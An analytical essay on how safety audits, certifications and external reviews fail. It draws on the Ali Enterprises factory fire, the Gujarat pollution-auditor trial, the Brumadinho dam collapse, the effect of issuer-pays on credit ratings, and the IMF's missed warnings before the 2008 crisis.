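Accident investigators often criticise the audits done before an accident, with claims such as "a better audit would have found the corroded pipe". Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, collected such counterfactual claims from 44 major accident reports and used them to infer what investigators think audits are for and how they fall short.

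Hutchinson and colleagues found nine types of audit failure, which they sorted into four groups. In one, auditors misread how serious a threat was. In another, an audit did not lead to timely action on a known problem that was getting worse. A third group involved confusion about an audit's purpose and scope. In the last, auditors paid too little attention to what was dangerous: they neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork rather than operations, or missed a threat while praising the site's performance. The researchers call this last failure "failing silently".

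An audit that fails without anyone noticing can be worse than no audit. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a plant has a serious hazard, and that auditors would find 70% of such hazards. After a clean audit, the manager should lower the estimate to about 3%. But if the auditors checked only paperwork and would have found just 10% of such hazards, the probability is still about 9%. The manager then underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly three and may spend the safety budget on something else. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people without good grounds.

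Since the 44 reports all concern disasters, they can't show how often audits fail, and the claims in them are the opinions of people who knew the outcome. *Audit masquerade*, another paper by the same group, is less exposed to this problem because it examined 327 corrective actions that resulted from audits. In an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, Hutchinson said that some audits were very poorly suited to exploring day-to-day work and its risks. Asked whether audits make work safer, he answered "Possibly, but it depends." The episode's notes describe a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety.

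Paperwork comes to dominate because it is easier to correct and check than physical hazards. If an auditor finds that a machine has no guard and that its risk assessment is out of date, someone can rewrite the assessment in an afternoon and email it as proof. Fitting the guard means stopping production, and the auditor has to come back to check it. Each finding counts as one item on the list, so a site can close most of its findings, and truthfully report this, while the machine remains as dangerous as before.

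### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire killed about 260 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi that mostly made jeans for the German retailer KiK. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety, wages, working hours and child labour.

The organisation that wrote the standard was several steps removed from the firm that inspected the factory. Social Accountability International, a nonprofit in New York, wrote the standard but inspected nothing itself. An affiliate licensed inspection firms, including RINA, an Italian company founded in 1861 to inspect ships. RINA issued the certificate but never visited the factory, according to The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012). It passed the work to a Pakistani firm, RI&CA, which it dealt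 with by telephone or at meetings outside Pakistan. RI&CA had no accreditation, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*.

Kamal's *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail* quotes a statement by RINA that the audit ran from 22 June to 5 July 2012, with ten days on site. The auditors reported that the factory had enough fire extinguishers, visible and within reach, that the passages to the exits were clear, and that managers kept the main and emergency exits unlocked while employees were inside.

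After the fire, federal investigators found that the factory had no fire alarms and that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Grilles covered the windows. A stitching supervisor told the New York Times that managers had installed them to stop theft.

Workers also described how managers prepared for visitors. The supervisor said they put up first-aid boxes before inspections and put them away afterwards. One man who had worked there for five years said fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Accountability for the Ali Enterprises Factory Fire*. Survivors recalled that managers threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors about their conditions. So the auditors may have accurately described what they saw during those ten days, including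 the unlocked doors.

Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, visited the factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company that was considering using it. He said he found a locked fire exit every time. In July 2012, managers showed him forms on which employees had supposedly confirmed receiving safety and evacuation training. The employees told him they had never had the training or signed the forms. Shaikh gave this account after the fire, and dated copies of his reports would be better evidence. But he is less likely to have misremembered a locked door than a vague sense of unease, and the federal investigators also found locked exits.

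In a statement that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre posted as *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said that an independent firm had also audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety findings remained. If all the factory's auditors announced their visits and relied on what managers showed them, their repeated approval should have reassured buyers little more than a single approval.

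RINA says that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. RINA (2018) points to substantial differences between the factory at the time of the audit and photographs taken afterwards, but says that it cannot release the audit report for legal reasons. Locks can change in two months, but Shaikh's visits count against the idea that the exits were normally open before then. If RINA is right, a certificate meant to describe how a factory is run became false within weeks. The OECD records that when campaigners complained under its guidelines for multinational companies, RINA also maintained that it had followed the accreditation rules. If that is true, auditors could follow the rules and still pass this building.

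Nobody has established what started the fire. A court sentenced two men to death over it, but Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026, observing that investigators had produced no evidence that anyone used chemicals to ignite it, as Abbasi reports in *Pakistan Supreme Court acquits MQM men sentenced to death*. A safety auditor could not have predicted arson or a particular spark, but could have counted the usable exits. The research group Forensic Architecture simulated the smoke and the escaping crowd in both the real building and versions that complied with the law, as described in *The Ali Enterprises Factory Fire*. A few more exits, accessible stairs and signposted escape routes would have saved many lives, according to ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany*. ECCHR, a legal group that supported the victims' claim against KiK, commissioned the simulations and so had an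 interest in the result, but the evidence that exits were locked does not depend on them.

### Better access and better methods

One could reply that this evidence counts against bad audits, not audits in general. Shaikh's visits support that view, since he found the locked exit at the same factory in the same summer. But in a defence quoted in Partners for Dignity and Rights' *The Karachi Fire* (2012), Social Accountability International said that false documents and pressure on workers were "regrettably common in some areas", and that even skilled auditors had trouble with them, as did government inspectors.

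Interviewing staff in private is the least expensive improvement. Shaikh exposed the false training forms by asking the people named on them. According to ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, many commercial audits include no interviews outside the factory, where workers could talk freely. Workers need that privacy when their jobs can depend on what they say. In *Fast and Flawed Inspections of Factories Abroad*, Auret van Heerden of the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group, told Clifford and Greenhouse (2013) that inspectors can never visit often enough and that giving workers a voice is what really keeps factories compliant. Workers are there every day, so they can report a door that managers lock again as soon as the auditors leave.

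Direct testing avoids relying on anyone's account. Schwartz and colleagues sent actors posing as patients, unannounced, to 22 primary care practices in New Jersey, where 59 of 64 doctors and other providers had volunteered to take part. The actors knew what had happened in the consulting room, so the researchers could check both the care and the accuracy of the notes. Similarly, a factory inspector can push a fire door to see whether it opens. Volunteers may be better than average, and testers can only try the situations they have thought of. Still, direct testing can reveal differences between what happened and what someone wrote down, which reading more files usually can't.

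Surprise visits have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests, given the Danish trial. They make the most sense for hazards that people can hide quickly. Social Accountability International sensibly arranged unannounced fire inspections at its certified factories in Pakistan, but only after the Karachi fire.

A second team can also re-inspect a random sample of the places that the first team passed. The sample need not be large. Suppose a tenth of the factories that a firm has certified have a locked exit that its auditors missed. Re-inspecting 20 factories gives an 88% chance of finding at least one locked exit, or 64% if the second team overlooks half of them. Finding one would alert the accreditor to a problem with the firm, though the remaining factories may still be dangerous. American banks that alternate between federal and state examiners routinely get this sort of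 second opinion.

Social Accountability International had something close to such a check, and it partly worked. English monitors who often travelled to Pakistan to review inspectors' work noticed that RI&CA's audits had led to 118 certificates between 2007 and 2012. Bureau Veritas, a larger firm, had awarded 46 there over a period twice as long, about a fifth of RI&CA's rate. One of the monitors, Vic Thorpe, said he passed on their concerns. The organisation's compliance arm increased its oversight but took no further action, and RI&CA was still inspecting factories in the summer of 2012.

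## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Factories that choose their own inspectors have a reason to hire a firm that passes more factories than its rivals, as RI&CA did in Pakistan. Reviewers who depend on the reviewed party for fees, contract renewals or future access have a reason to soften their findings, and they can do so without lying. An inspector can visit on a quiet day, give a manager a week to fix a fault before recording it, or use whichever of two accepted calculations gives the more favourable result. Each choice may be defensible, but if they all favour the client, the report will greatly understate the risks.

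Clients can also get lenient reviews by choosing among honest reviewers. Suppose a plant has a serious fault, and each honest reviewer independently has a 70% chance of flagging it. If the plant's managers can get preliminary opinions from three reviewers and hire the one whose opinion is most favourable, there is a 66% chance that at least one will have missed the fault. The detection rate then falls from 70% to 34% without any dishonesty by the reviewers, though perhaps with some by the managers.

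### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that the state's High Court set up in 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit by a private auditor, whom they hired and paid. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

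The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review.

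The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly selected half of the plants, assigned each of these an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

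Towards the end of 2010 the colleges also back-checked a sample of the other plants, without warning their auditors. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors had reported 73% of these plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and 7% above it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. They would have shown the same cluster if plants had been keeping their emissions just within the law, so auditors seem to have been making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because inventing an ordinary passing reading cost less than taking a real one.

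The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants combined, calculated from the researchers' estimates. "Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Share of readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, back-checks | New system, auditors | New system, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Over the limit | 16% | 44% | 33% | 39% |

Under the old system, auditors reported at most about a third of the violations, since they recorded only 16% of readings as over the limit when the true share was 44%. Under the new system, they reported at most about 85%. The share of readings that auditors falsely passed fell by about 80%. Readings still clustered under the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

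Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' emissions. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is consistent with how the regulator enforced the limit, because owners of plants slightly over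 it had little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit.

### What the trial leaves open

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. They therefore cannot say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the back-checks. Two findings hint that the bonuses and the back-checks contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, although that timing was not randomised. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at an old-system plant also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised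 that someone might check there too.

The changes probably depend on each other, so copying only the cheapest one would probably not produce the same result. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Randomly assigned auditors would still have to cut corners if the regulator paid them less than a proper audit costs.

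The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. Around 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, and there are signs that these included especially dirty plants, which most needed an honest audit. Pollution is also unusually easy to check because a second team can measure the same chimney a week later, whereas no one can re-measure a bank managers' competence in the same way.

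Still, the package looks like good value. The researchers tentatively estimate that it costs about $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, but they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Factory auditors

Gujarat's plants both chose and paid their auditors. These two roles were mostly separate in the factory audits covered by *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016). The buyer, usually a multinational brand, nearly always decided which factories to audit and whether the factory would pay. The data cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, all by one large auditing company. Auditors checked for violations such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 per audit.

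The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories couldn't affect the result. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid, or about half a violation per audit. This distortion is far smaller than the one in Gujarat, possibly because these factories usually couldn't switch to a more lenient firm. If so, who chooses the reviewer matters more than who pays, but the two settings differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

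Auditors also recorded 4% fewer violations if someone on the team had audited the factory before, even after accounting for who paid and how many audits the factory had already had. Returning auditors may have grown friendly with the managers. They may also have checked the same things as last time, which would leave the kind of permanent blind spot that more frequent reviews can't fix. Rotating auditors would help with both problems, but new auditors need time to understand a complicated institution. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year so that they have time to learn a client's books.

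Training had an effect of similar size. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Auditors with more years at the company also found more violations, up to a point, but postgraduate degrees made no detectable difference. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams recorded 7% more, perhaps because many factory workers are women and speak more openly to other women. Unannounced audits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance, which is consistent with the disappointing results of the Danish hospital trial.

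Nobody back-checked these audits, so a higher count might mean that auditors caught more real violations or that they reported more trivial ones. It seems unlikely that auditors would report more trivial violations just because the buyer is paying, but the data can't rule it out.

### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho, in Minas Gerais, Brazil, and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. Twice a year, Vale had to give the mining regulator a specialist auditor's declaration that the dam was stable, or stop operating it. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable four months before the collapse, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

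Auditors at Ali Enterprises may never have seen the locked doors, but the reviewers at Brumadinho knew the dam's safety factor. This is the strength holding a slope in place divided by the force pushing it down, so a slope with a factor of 1 is about to slide. Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026) reports that the certificate was based on a factor of 1.09. To pass the dam, TÜV SÜD lowered its required minimum below the factor it had measured. It cited a scientific article in support, but an inquiry set up by Vale's board found that the article was not meant to establish minimum safety factors.

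That inquiry also found a conflict of interest in how Vale hired TÜV SÜD. Around the time of the audit, TÜV SÜD accepted a much larger consultancy contract from Vale, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's commentary on the findings, *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho foi causada por uma normalização das divergências*. An auditor in that position can lose the larger contract as well as the audit fee if it refuses to sign.

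Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale told a TÜV SÜD engineer to declare the dam stable or risk losing the contract. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* reports that, according to the prosecutors' investigation, a TÜV SÜD expert had warned colleagues and a Vale representative in May 2018 that the dam was unstable and that the necessary work would close the mine for two or three years. A prosecutor quoted by Agência Brasil (2020) described a system of "retaliation and reward" in which Vale denied contracts to auditing firms that disagreed with it. If that is right, Vale could keep replacing auditors until one agreed.

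TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD por desastre* reports the company's position that its subsidiary followed Brazilian law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when the subsidiary issued the declarations, and that an official inspection in November 2018 raised no safety concerns. A Munich court began questioning the company's engineers in December 2026 in a civil case brought by about 1,500 claimants, and expects to rule in 2027. One question for the court's technical expert is whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough. In 2023, Vale paid $56 million to settle American charges that it had manipulated safety audits, without admitting or denying the charges, according to Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million Over U.S. Regulator Dam Safety Charges* (2023).

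One technical point in the certifier's favour is that the dam failed suddenly and no monitoring device had picked up signs beforehand, according to a panel of experts cited in Mining Journal's *Vale report faults poor drainage for Brumadinho failure*. But an auditor did not need to predict the day of the failure. Vale had known of safety problems at the dam since 2003, according to its own inquiry, summarised in Jasi's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*. The warning period therefore probably lasted many years, and a refusal to sign in 2018 would have obliged Vale to stop operating the dam.

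### Whether reputation keeps reviewers honest

Defenders of client-paid reviews reply that a firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them, because clients won't pay for a certificate that people don't believe.

Whether reputation keeps a reviewer honest depends on how likely a soft review is to come to light. Suppose an honest report would lose the reviewer a client worth $1 million, and a soft one has a 2% chance of ending in a disaster that costs the reviewer $30 million. The expected cost of the soft report is $600,000, so the reviewer is better off writing it. Deterring the reviewer would take a loss of over $50 million. If back-checks raised the chance of exposure to 20%, a loss of just over $5 million would be enough. Reputation works poorly for building risks because the harm may come years later, when the reviewer's staff have moved on and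 the reviewer can argue that conditions changed.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. They offer a good test because they are few and well known, and investors constantly compare their ratings. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, four years after its rival Moody's did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

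The rise alone doesn't prove that the new ratings were worse. S&P might have been too harsh before, and *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* points out that issuers who pay an agency should also be more willing to share private information with it. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was lower quality. Better information would not obviously produce that pattern.

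Evidence from closer to the 2008 crisis supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of complex securities built from pools of debt. At one agency, the internal team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings, so the agency had the skill to rate them better. The gap between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

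The most famous failures are weaker evidence. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs investor-paid ratings* notes that the three big agencies still rated Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers as relatively safe investments days before they went bankrupt. But these are only three cases, all notorious, and agencies may hesitate to downgrade a struggling company because the downgrade itself could bankrupt it.

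In the agencies' defence, the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, found that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the disrupted mortgage markets of 2008–09. Concern for their reputation, or professional pride, may well have led the agencies to keep the ratings in roughly the right order. But an agency can rank every security correctly and still understate the risk of all of them. Investors who buy only top-rated bonds, expecting almost none to default, need an accurate measure of risk as well as an accurate ranking.

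Reviewers can also benefit from a reputation for leniency. There is some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more, yet the old system still produced mostly worthless reports. People who read a review value accuracy, but many of those who commission one prefer leniency, so a reputation for leniency can be worth more to a reviewer when the reviewed party does the hiring.

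### Dependence without a fee

Changing who pays a reviewer does not remove every reason for leniency. When Moody's became a listed company in 2000, two shareholders together held about 23.5% of it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to the bonds of companies in which these shareholders had important stakes. The difference grew with the size of the stake and the time they had held it. Those companies paid S&P for ratings too, so fees alone can't easily explain the difference.

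A reviewer who takes no money may still need the institution's permission to return. Without access there is no next review, and the reviewer's staff may have built their careers on knowing that one institution. This applies as much to a charity that inspects prisons at the governor's invitation as to a nonprofit that reviews an AI developer. The reviewer may even have a public-spirited reason to soften a finding, which is to keep access for next year, when there could be something worse to find. That reasoning might be right on a particular occasion, but a reviewer who follows it every year will never publish the finding that access was supposed to make possible.

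Reviewers with a legal right of entry, such as bank examiners, have little reason to fear being shut out. But that right doesn't oblige staff to volunteer information, and examiners learn more, and faster, from staff who do than from those who answer only the exact question. So even examiners have some reason to stay on good terms with the people they examine.

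## How reviewers judge what they see: the IMF before the 2008 crisis

Reviewers who have good access and no fee to lose still have to decide what their evidence means. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF's staff had both advantages. The countries they reviewed could not hire a more lenient rival, and rich countries usually gave them the information they asked for. The staff read much of the relevant evidence and mostly concluded that the financial system was sound.

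### Two kinds of review

Article IV consultations, named after the article of the IMF's founding agreement that requires them, cover a country's whole economy. Before 2008, the economists who ran them mostly specialised in growth, inflation and government budgets, and many of them thought banks mattered little to the wider economy.

The Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) is a closer examination of a country's banks, markets and regulators. The IMF and the World Bank introduced it in 1999, after the crises of the 1990s showed how much a stable economy depends on healthy banks. Assessors rely heavily on stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose if, for example, house prices fell by a fifth. They give the government a confidential summary and then prepare a report for the IMF's Board. Some countries have a shorter update instead of a full assessment. Before the crisis, governments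 could refuse an FSAP. The IMF's publication rules also allow market-sensitive information to be deleted from reports.

The IMF reviews the world as a whole in two flagship reports, both published twice a year. The *World Economic Outlook* contains its growth forecasts, and the *Global Financial Stability Report* covers banks and markets.

### How the evaluators judged the IMF

The 2011 study by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office covers 2004 to the start of the crisis in mid-2007. The evaluators read internal and published documents and interviewed staff, Board members and government officials. One background paper covers 40 economies, including the G20, several financial centres and the countries, other than the poorest, that later needed IMF help. The evaluators found few clear warnings from the IMF, whose main message was still optimistic in April 2007.

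The IMF's evaluators used hindsight deliberately, because they wanted to draw lessons rather than hold people to account. For the United States, they compared staff only with the analysts who had shown the most foresight, and they acknowledge that this makes their conclusions harsher. They also chose many countries because the crisis had hit them hard, so their sample can't provide a false alarm rate. But their main evidence is documents written at the time, which leave little doubt about what staff told governments.

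### What staff told the United States and Britain

In the years before the crisis, American lenders made more and more mortgage loans to subprime borrowers, people with a high risk of default. Banks bundled many of these loans into securities and sold them to investors around the world. IMF staff thought this process, called securitisation, made banks safer by spreading losses widely. In 2005 they described the American financial sector as "resilient and well regulated".

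In June 2006, as American house prices were peaking, IMF staff estimated that prices in 2005 had been 15–20% above the range that economic fundamentals could explain. They concluded that this was "probably not" a bubble. According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, they were reassured that the riskiest kinds of mortgage were fairly new and had many different owners.

That year staff also estimated how a property slump would affect the largest American banking groups. They found that average capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses, would fall by only about one percentage point, from more than 11%. But they counted only the loans that banks had kept, and left out mortgage-backed securities because they assumed banks could sell these at face value if necessary. These securities may have been the riskiest part of the banks' property holdings. In 2007 and 2008, investors fled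 from them and banks could no longer count on selling them.

Staff first analysed subprime lending in their July 2007 report, more than six months after borrowers' difficulties had become visible. Even then they wrote that the core banks were "in a sound financial position" and that risks to the system as a whole appeared low.

The United States had no FSAP before the crisis because its government turned down repeated requests between 2004 and 2007. An FSAP would have brought in more experienced financial specialists, who might have noticed what the Article IV team missed. But Britain's experience suggests that they might also have offered reassurance. In a follow-up assessment in February 2006, IMF staff noted that British banks were relying more on wholesale funding (money borrowed from financial markets rather than ordinary depositors), that their asset quality was falling and that subprime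 lending was growing. They still called the banking system "one of the strongest among advanced economies". The IMF later conceded that an FSAP might not have found the problems in American subprime lending.

### What staff told Iceland and Ireland

Iceland's banks grew from about the size of the country's yearly output in 2003 to almost ten times yearly output before the crisis. This risk was unusually easy to see, because a government will struggle to rescue banks so much larger than its economy. IMF staff noted the banks' size in their 2007 Article IV report but did not treat it as urgent. They worried more about the economy overheating, called Iceland's medium-term prospects "enviable" and thought the banks were well placed to withstand large shocks.

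Investment banks were already raising serious doubts about Iceland's three largest private banks. A member of the IMF's Board said Iceland was operating like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. After the 2007 review, the IMF left its Iceland team without a leader for about six months.

In August 2008, shortly before Iceland's banks collapsed, the IMF issued two reports on the country that could have given its officials grounds for either alarm or calm. The Article IV team warned that the economy could face "severe financial strain" if foreign funding remained scarce. The FSAP team listed many weaknesses but said stress tests suggested the banks were resilient. It counted the banks' growing deposits from savers abroad as a strength, and mentioned only in passing that such deposits might be volatile.

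Ireland received better warnings than Britain, although the same unit of the IMF's European department covered both. Staff pointed out that Irish banks were exposed to an overheated property market, and they supported tighter rules for mortgages that were large relative to the value of the home. But in mid-2006 Ireland's FSAP update concluded that the "outlook for the financial system is positive" and cited the variety of the banks' wholesale funding as a strength. In 2007 the Article IV team named several risks but still expected prosperity to continue.

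Spain had a full FSAP in 2006, and IMF staff warned more strongly about debt and house prices there. But in 2007 they thought high private debt threatened growth more than it threatened the banks, partly because the FSAP had found that the banks could survive a range of large shocks.

### Warnings inside the IMF

Some people at the IMF saw important parts of the problem. In a speech at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole in August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, argued that financial innovation and incentives to take risks could make the financial system more fragile. He said banks might stop lending to each other if some suffered losses and nobody knew which ones. This is roughly what began to happen two years later. The IMF put the speech on its website, but staff did not follow it up in their work programme or in the flagship reports.

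A Board member warned in spring 2005 that staff were describing "the calm before the storm". The following year, the Board's comments on the *Global Financial Stability Report* included the point that banks might still bear risks they had sold. If a bank sold bad loans to a hedge fund and also lent to that fund, losses on the loans could still reach the bank. A team preparing for talks on global trade imbalances sketched how a financial crisis might spread, but nobody pursued its concerns.

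The *Global Financial Stability Report* also contained warnings about complacent investors and complex financial products. Staff described these risks in general terms, without saying how large the losses could be, and surrounded the warnings with reassurance. In September 2004, for example, they wrote that it was hard to see where threats to the system could come from in the short term. The IMF's public statements relied mainly on the more optimistic *World Economic Outlook*. When the *Global Financial Stability Report* became more cautious in April 2007, the rest of the IMF's public message hardly changed.

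In May 2007 an FSAP team raised concerns about the high borrowing and foreign exposure of Switzerland's two largest banks. It recommended stricter supervision of them, especially of their ability to meet sudden demands for cash. But the Article IV team played down the risks to the financial system in its own report that year and left out the recommendation.

The IMF needed a way to investigate serious concerns, because any large group of economists will include some pessimists and it could not simply have adopted the view of whoever was most alarmed. The evaluators found it unclear who was responsible for following up Rajan's concerns.

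### Why staff made the wrong judgement

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office ranked weak analysis as the most important cause of the missing warnings in country reviews, followed by poor coordination, internal management and, last, political pressure. The office admits that this ranking is subjective, and the causes overlap.

#### Groupthink

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people to argue within shared assumptions without questioning them. Most IMF staff were macroeconomists, and the prevailing view among them was that market discipline would prevent serious trouble at financial institutions. Their incentives also discouraged dissent. Several senior staff told the IMF's evaluators that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and most respondents to a staff survey said their research had to fit the IMF's views. Staff also saw that colleagues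 who agreed with the consensus were not penalised when it proved wrong.

The IMF's staff replied that groupthink is "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that they had probably considered contrary views but wrongly judged that the mainstream had better evidence. They also noted that the people the evaluators praised for foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American or British universities, while most financial experts of all backgrounds had missed the crisis.

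This is a good reason to doubt that hiring people from more varied backgrounds would have been enough, but it is a less convincing defence of how staff weighed the evidence. If staff had carefully considered the contrary views and rejected them, one would expect their reports to explain why. They rarely referred to outside analysts who warned of growing risks in financial markets.

#### Intellectual capture

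Intellectual capture happens when reviewers come to see an institution as its own managers see it. Unlike the capture of regulators who depend on an industry for jobs or money, it requires no reward. The Federal Reserve had many more economists working on the American economy than the IMF did, and better access to data on individual banks. Some IMF staff wondered what they could add. IMF managers sent their most experienced financial specialists to other countries, where they expected the specialists to have more influence.

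Deferring to people who know more is often sensible, but a reviewer who does so no longer provides a second opinion. If IMF staff judged American banks safe on the strength of the Federal Reserve's confidence, a finance minister elsewhere might have mistaken one institution's judgement for the independent conclusion of two.

#### The belief that rich economies were safe

After the crises of the 1990s, the IMF concentrated on finding weaknesses in emerging economies and paid less attention to the serious financial crises in Japan and the Scandinavian countries. Comparing its reviews of rich and emerging economies provides some of the best evidence about its judgement, because the same institution was looking at similar weaknesses in the same years.

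In Latvia, a property boom came with a current account deficit of more than 20% of output, so the country relied heavily on money from abroad. IMF staff grew increasingly alarmed in their reports from 2004 onwards. They identified the kind of bank weaknesses that other teams missed in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Spain. In 2009 Latvia's output fell by 18%. Some IMF staff could therefore recognise this kind of danger, but a dispute about the exchange rate kept the IMF from issuing its 2007 report on the country.

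In 2001 the IMF had also started a confidential Vulnerability Exercise, which rated the risk of crisis in emerging economies. By September 2007 it had rated every emerging economy that later needed a new IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. This 100% detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many countries received the same ratings but avoided a crisis, because rating every country "medium" would have produced the same result.

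Some senior staff and Board members suggested including rich countries in the exercise in 2003–04, but the IMF did not decide to include them until October 2008. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments. In 2009 staff applied a new version of the exercise to 2006 data and found that it would have identified the United States, Britain and Iceland as high-risk. But they had designed this version after learning which countries got into trouble.

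Confidence in rich countries' financial systems also affected the IMF's advice. In 2007 staff noted that Canada's cautious banks earned much lower returns than American ones, and suggested that fewer regulatory barriers could make the sector more dynamic. Two years later, after Canada's banks had come through the crisis well, staff praised the country's strong supervision and regulation. Reviewers with a mistaken theory can therefore not only miss a risk but also encourage a sound institution to take it on.

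#### Teams that did not combine their findings

In one survey, almost half of respondents from the departments that reviewed individual countries said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. The most common reason was that it contained nothing specific to the country they reviewed. Other departments commented on draft country reports, but usually after the team had made up its mind, so the team changed very little. As a result, a reviewer who knew about subprime securities and a reviewer who knew about German banks might never have pooled their knowledge and realised that German banks owned the securities.

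#### Weak tools and missing data

The economic models that IMF staff most respected represented financial markets only crudely, so they were little help in understanding how bank losses might cause a recession. Stress tests estimated the immediate losses from a shock, but typically not what would happen if frightened lenders then withdrew their money or banks all tried to sell the same assets.

Staff also misread household finances. They were reassured that households owned more than they owed, but much of this wealth was housing valued at inflated prices, and the debts would not shrink if those prices fell. A family with a $300,000 house and a $240,000 mortgage appears to have $60,000 of wealth, but if house prices fall by a quarter, it will owe $15,000 more than its house is worth.

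The evaluators did not think missing data was a main cause of the failure. They pointed out that staff had ignored or misread plenty of available data, such as figures on credit growth. In April 2008, staff estimated without any new data that financial losses could reach $1 trillion. Staff disagreed with the evaluators, arguing that supervisors had refused to share important information and that better data could have shown whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it.

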